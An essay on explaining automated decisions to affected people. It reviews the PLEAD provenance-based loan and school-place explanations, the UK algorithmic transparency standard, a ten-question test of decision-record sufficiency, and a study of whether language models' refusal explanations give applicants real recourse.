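Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, describe a loan prototype that computer scientists and lawyers built in three months with the UK's data protection regulator. The provenance of a decision is a record of what data passed through which steps and who was responsible for each. The team continued the work in the PLEAD project ("Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions").

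In the prototype, a machine learning model estimates the probability that an applicant won't repay. The system approves applications at 20% or below, rejects those above 50%, and sends the rest to a loan officer, whose decision the software simulates.

The team started from the law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, so an applicant may want to know whether a person took part. The team and the regulator's experts used provisions like this to draw up 13 kinds of explanation. They wrote a sample answer for each and worked backwards to the data it would need.

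The provenance record is a graph of linked items. Application 48 is a request for $35,000 from a plant operator who earns $90,000 a year. The graph links the application, a credit history and a credit score to the step in which a computer ran the model. The model estimated a 35.4% probability of non-payment and recommended approval. Because 35.4% lies between the two thresholds, the graph has another step, in which credit officer 112 reviewed the same items and the recommendation, then refused the loan.

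To answer the question about automation, the software finds the step in the graph that produced the final decision, which is labelled "human-led activity". It then fills in a template to answer no and explain that a credit officer reviewed the automated recommendation and based the decision on that recommendation, the application, the credit history and the credit score.

From this, the applicant can learn that the restriction on solely automated decisions probably doesn't apply, but not why the officer went against the recommendation, because the graph contains no reason. The graph also represents the model as a single step, so the software can report the model's inputs but not how the model weighed them.

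The prototype could generate eight of the 13 kinds of explanation. It left out those about fairness and discrimination because the team found no agreed definitions, and two others because they required data about human processes outside the loan system.

### The same refusal for the applicant and the staff

PLEAD applied the method to credit cards and school places. For each sentence, an engineer writes both a query to fetch the data and a plan with gaps for that data and for words that depend on the reader. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the applicant reads about "your credit score" and the bank's staff read about "the borrower's credit score".

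The 12 sentences for school places took about two hours each. The 34 for credit cards took 6.5 hours each, but that includes some of the time spent building the software. The engineers were experienced and had co-written the paper. The figures leave out the legal analysis and the work of connecting the software to a real bank's systems.

If only the pronouns changed, both readers would learn the same facts. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, go further and write separate explanations of one refused loan for the applicant and for the staff who monitor such decisions. In shortened form, they compare as follows:

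| | Applicant's version | Staff version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Negative credit history | Credit score of 715, below the threshold of 750 |
| Payments behind it | Three late payments | Two late payments and one missed payment |
| What would have reversed the decision | Not stated | A score above 750 |
| Alternative considered | Not stated | A loan of up to £10,000, outside the bank's 20% tolerance |

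The two versions also contradict each other. Both refer to payment record 70553, but the payment is "late" in the applicant's version and "missed" in the staff version. Software that filled in both sentences from the same entry should not produce this mismatch, so this is a good reason to generate the versions instead of writing them separately.

A sample letter about school places gives more detail. It tells parents that their son ranked 33rd among the children who qualified by distance, that the school admitted only the first 18 of them, and how many children it admitted under each of its five rules. Those five numbers add up to 185, although the school has 175 places. The figures are only illustrative, but a parent who received them in a real letter could ask about the extra ten, which they couldn't do if the letter said only that the school was oversubscribed.

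Tsakalakis and colleagues collected feedback from eight people at a credit reference agency and four in a school admissions team. The feedback was very positive, and they report that all the focus group participants thought the explanations went further than their existing practice. But the people described as consumers of explanations were staff who answer customers' questions. No refused applicants or disappointed parents took part, so while the evaluation shows that the organisations would find the explanations useful, it doesn't show whether the people who receive them would understand them.

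### Two tiers for the British public

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template*, which public bodies fill in and publish to describe their software, has two tiers. The government's lead on algorithmic transparency told the Open Government Partnership that the first concisely describes what a tool does and why, while the second covers matters such as technical specifications and data. Because the records describe tools rather than individual decisions, someone refused a benefit could learn how a tool works but not what it did with her claim.

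The tiers came out of research with members of the public. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), participants began with almost no awareness that public bodies used algorithms. Even after seeing examples, they thought they would be unlikely to use information about the algorithms in daily life, but they still wanted it to be public. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) reports that participants expected experts, journalists and civil society groups to read the detailed tier on their behalf.

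In that research, the first tier was an active notice to people affected by an algorithm. The standard puts both tiers in a public register, so a citizen has to look up even the short version.

Most of the evidence of use is about departments. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* counts more than 70 published records by May 2025. By the end of that year, central departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope in March. The service also reports that in March 2026 it evaluated the records' effect on public trust by analysing the records themselves, but it gives no results. Such an analysis could find unclear or incomplete records, but only a study of readers could show whether the first tier helps the public.

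### Ten questions for a decision record

No reader's version can be better than the record behind it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a standard for such records. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things with the decision:

- explain why the decision-maker reached it
- bound it, which means working out what others may rely on it for
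- re-derive it, or see why that is impossible
- challenge it.

These uses lead to ten questions. Brandes justifies each with a removal test: a record that doesn't answer the question leaves the reader unable to do at least one of the four things.

The table applies the questions to a variation on the van loan, in which the applicant also sent a signed contract for ten more months of work. The last column gives Brandes's grades for the EU's content moderation database, based on what its schema can record.

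| Question | Possible answer for the van loan | EU schema |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asserted, and by whom? | The applicant claimed to have proved her income | Partly |
| 2. Why was this not already settled? | The bank's policy doesn't mention contracts for future work | No |
| 3. On what material did someone decide? | Two months of invoices and the contract | Yes |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Loan officer 12 | Yes |
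| 5. Under which rule, and how applied? | Twelve months of proof required; the officer did not count the contract | Yes |
| 6. What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Refusal of this application only | Yes |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | That her income is too low | Partly |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | The policy is unchanged and she has sent no further proof | No |
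| 9. Can someone re-derive it? | The count of months, but not the judgement about the contract | No |
| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | New documents or a misread contract; the bank's review desk | No |

The schema therefore covers four questions in full, two in part and four not at all. It omits the route for challenges partly because the information is split into layers, and that route belongs in the statement sent to the user.

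#### What software can and cannot check

Brandes distinguishes four properties that people easily confuse, including conformance and adequacy. A record conforms if it passes the checks that software can make using general rules, such as whether every field has an entry and whether the dates are in a possible order. It is adequate if its answers are specific enough to use. "Contact the responsible department" would fill the tenth field, but it takes a reader to notice that the applicant still wouldn't know where to write.

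Fidelity is whether the record is true. If officer 12 never opened the contract, the record is false but may contain no sign of this, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as a log of who opened the file. Merits are whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can describe a bad decision, which is useful because a reviewer who thinks the contract should have counted can see where the officer went wrong.

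Brandes tested software checks on 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one defect. Validation against the schema of Brandes's own record format caught all 51 copies that lacked a required property and none of the other 113. Three additional checks caught the rest, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so the totals are weak evidence about real records. Two individual cases are more informative. The schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty, and a record that misreported a dissenting vote as agreement passed every check.

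#### Real records from 25 platforms

Brandes then examined 25 real statements from the EU database, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, although the schema has a field for one. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In a better statement, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use.

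Brandes worked alone and wrote the questions with this record format in view. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person coded them. The judgements are fairly delicate, and under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through, the 18 becomes 24. Brandes also corrected three of the grades for the schema, which was first graded as answering two questions in full, three in part and five not at all. All but two of the statements came from a single day.

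The four uses plausibly describe what readers need, but no user study has tested whether people with a sufficient record can explain or challenge a decision better than people with an ordinary one.

### Could a language model translate for everyone?

PLEAD's engineers wrote a plan for every sentence. A language model could instead explain the full record to whoever asks, in any language and at any reading level. Applicants would then have little use for stock phrases such as "income not verified", and the shared codes might seem unnecessary.

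*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well models explain refusals. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations under seven sets of rules. Three sets covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four controlled access to computer systems. An explanation offered recourse if changing the facts it named could reverse the decision. Because the rules were exact, software could calculate whether an explanation met this test.

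One family had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A model's explanation correctly cited the high assets but omitted the home. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

The general condition is short. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for the refusal, leaving out whatever the person is asking for. Let C be the facts that the explanation names and that the person could change without asking for something else. The explanation offers recourse only if

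C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

so it has to name at least one fact from every set. In the housing case, R₁ is the assets and R₂ is the home, and the explanation misses R₂. Several independent grounds can defeat a short list of credit reasons in the same way, even if every reason on it is correct.

The following results are for refusals with more than one sufficient reason. Each range runs from the worst model in the group to the best.

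| Models | Recourse when asked for a short explanation | Recourse when asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92–99% | 96–99% |

The best models rarely fail on these cases, but they do worse as the number of reasons grows. When there were at least four independent reasons, the five Anthropic and OpenAI models offered recourse in 84% of refusals on average, while the small open models did so in 12%.

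The measure is also optimistic because it counts any change to the named facts that would work, even one the model never suggested. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly would have worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

An auditor who checks only whether the reasons are true will miss explanations that offer no recourse. GPT-6 Luna rated a sample of explanations for correctness and gave 84% of them one of the top two ratings, but those ratings hardly distinguished explanations that offered recourse from those that did not. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly.

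No people tested the advice. In a small additional experiment, six language models acted as readers and chose which facts to change in 120 refusals. Given one correct reason, they chose changes that addressed every ground for refusal in 1% to 4% of trials. Given all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. Arunkumar V cautions that this is not evidence of how people read explanations. A model also labelled the facts named in each explanation, though verdicts on recourse based on its labels matched those based on a human's in 95% of a sample of 200.

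#### Why the codes remain useful

The experiment is a good reason to base the model's words on an exact record. One of the strongest open models offered recourse in 97% of refusals when it could read the rules, but in only 58% when it could not. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. When software first worked out every reason and gave the list to three small models, they averaged 95%.

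A bank could therefore let the decision system identify the reasons and use a language model only to word them. PLEAD's team rejected generative models because a legally required explanation must not mislead. The results for the best models weaken that objection, though less for refusals with many reasons.

Better translation makes codes less important in the applicant's letter, but the record still needs shared terms. PLEAD's software finds the relevant data by labels such as "credit record" and cannot build the explanation if a label is missing. Regulators need the same labels to count refusals across banks. And no model can recover details that a code has dropped.

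### Who may open the full record

Showing each reader a different version of the record could give the fullest account to those who already hold power. In PLEAD's loan samples, the bank's staff could see the score, the threshold and the possibility of a smaller loan of £10,000. The applicant's version left out all three, although someone who urgently needed money might have gladly accepted the smaller loan. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the internal explanations are richer and that the industry partners approved the samples. They think applicants would probably need more information, such as how much weight each factor had.

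A better response to this inequality is to give each reader a short version first and let anyone open the others. The British standard follows this approach, and anyone can read its detailed tier. A single text for everyone would not remove the inequality, because staff could still look up the threshold in the bank's systems. PLEAD's sentences include record numbers that could work as links, so an applicant could click on "late payment" and see which payment the bank meant.

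People who are allowed to open a layer may still not understand it. The BritainThinks participants expected experts to read the details for them. That can work for a tool that affects thousands of people, because one journalist can inform them all, but a journalist is unlikely to study one woman's loan file. She might take it to a debt adviser or ask a language model about it, but either would need access to the same layer that the bank's staff can see.

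There are also reasons to restrict access to some layers of the record. A parent who could see the full record behind the school letter might find out which other children were in public care. If a bank claims that its model is a trade secret, a court might see more than the customer does. Arunkumar V notes that naming every reason for a refusal can help an attacker probe a computer system's defences, but argues for naming them all in benefits decisions, because an applicant who learns only one of three reasons may lose months.

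The reply is therefore convincing only if someone other than the organisation that made the decision has the final say over the exceptions. The applicant also needs to know that something is missing before she can object. A bank could list each withheld field in her letter with the reason for withholding it, for example "cut-off score: trade secret". She still wouldn't know the cut-off, but she would know what to ask a regulator or court to examine.
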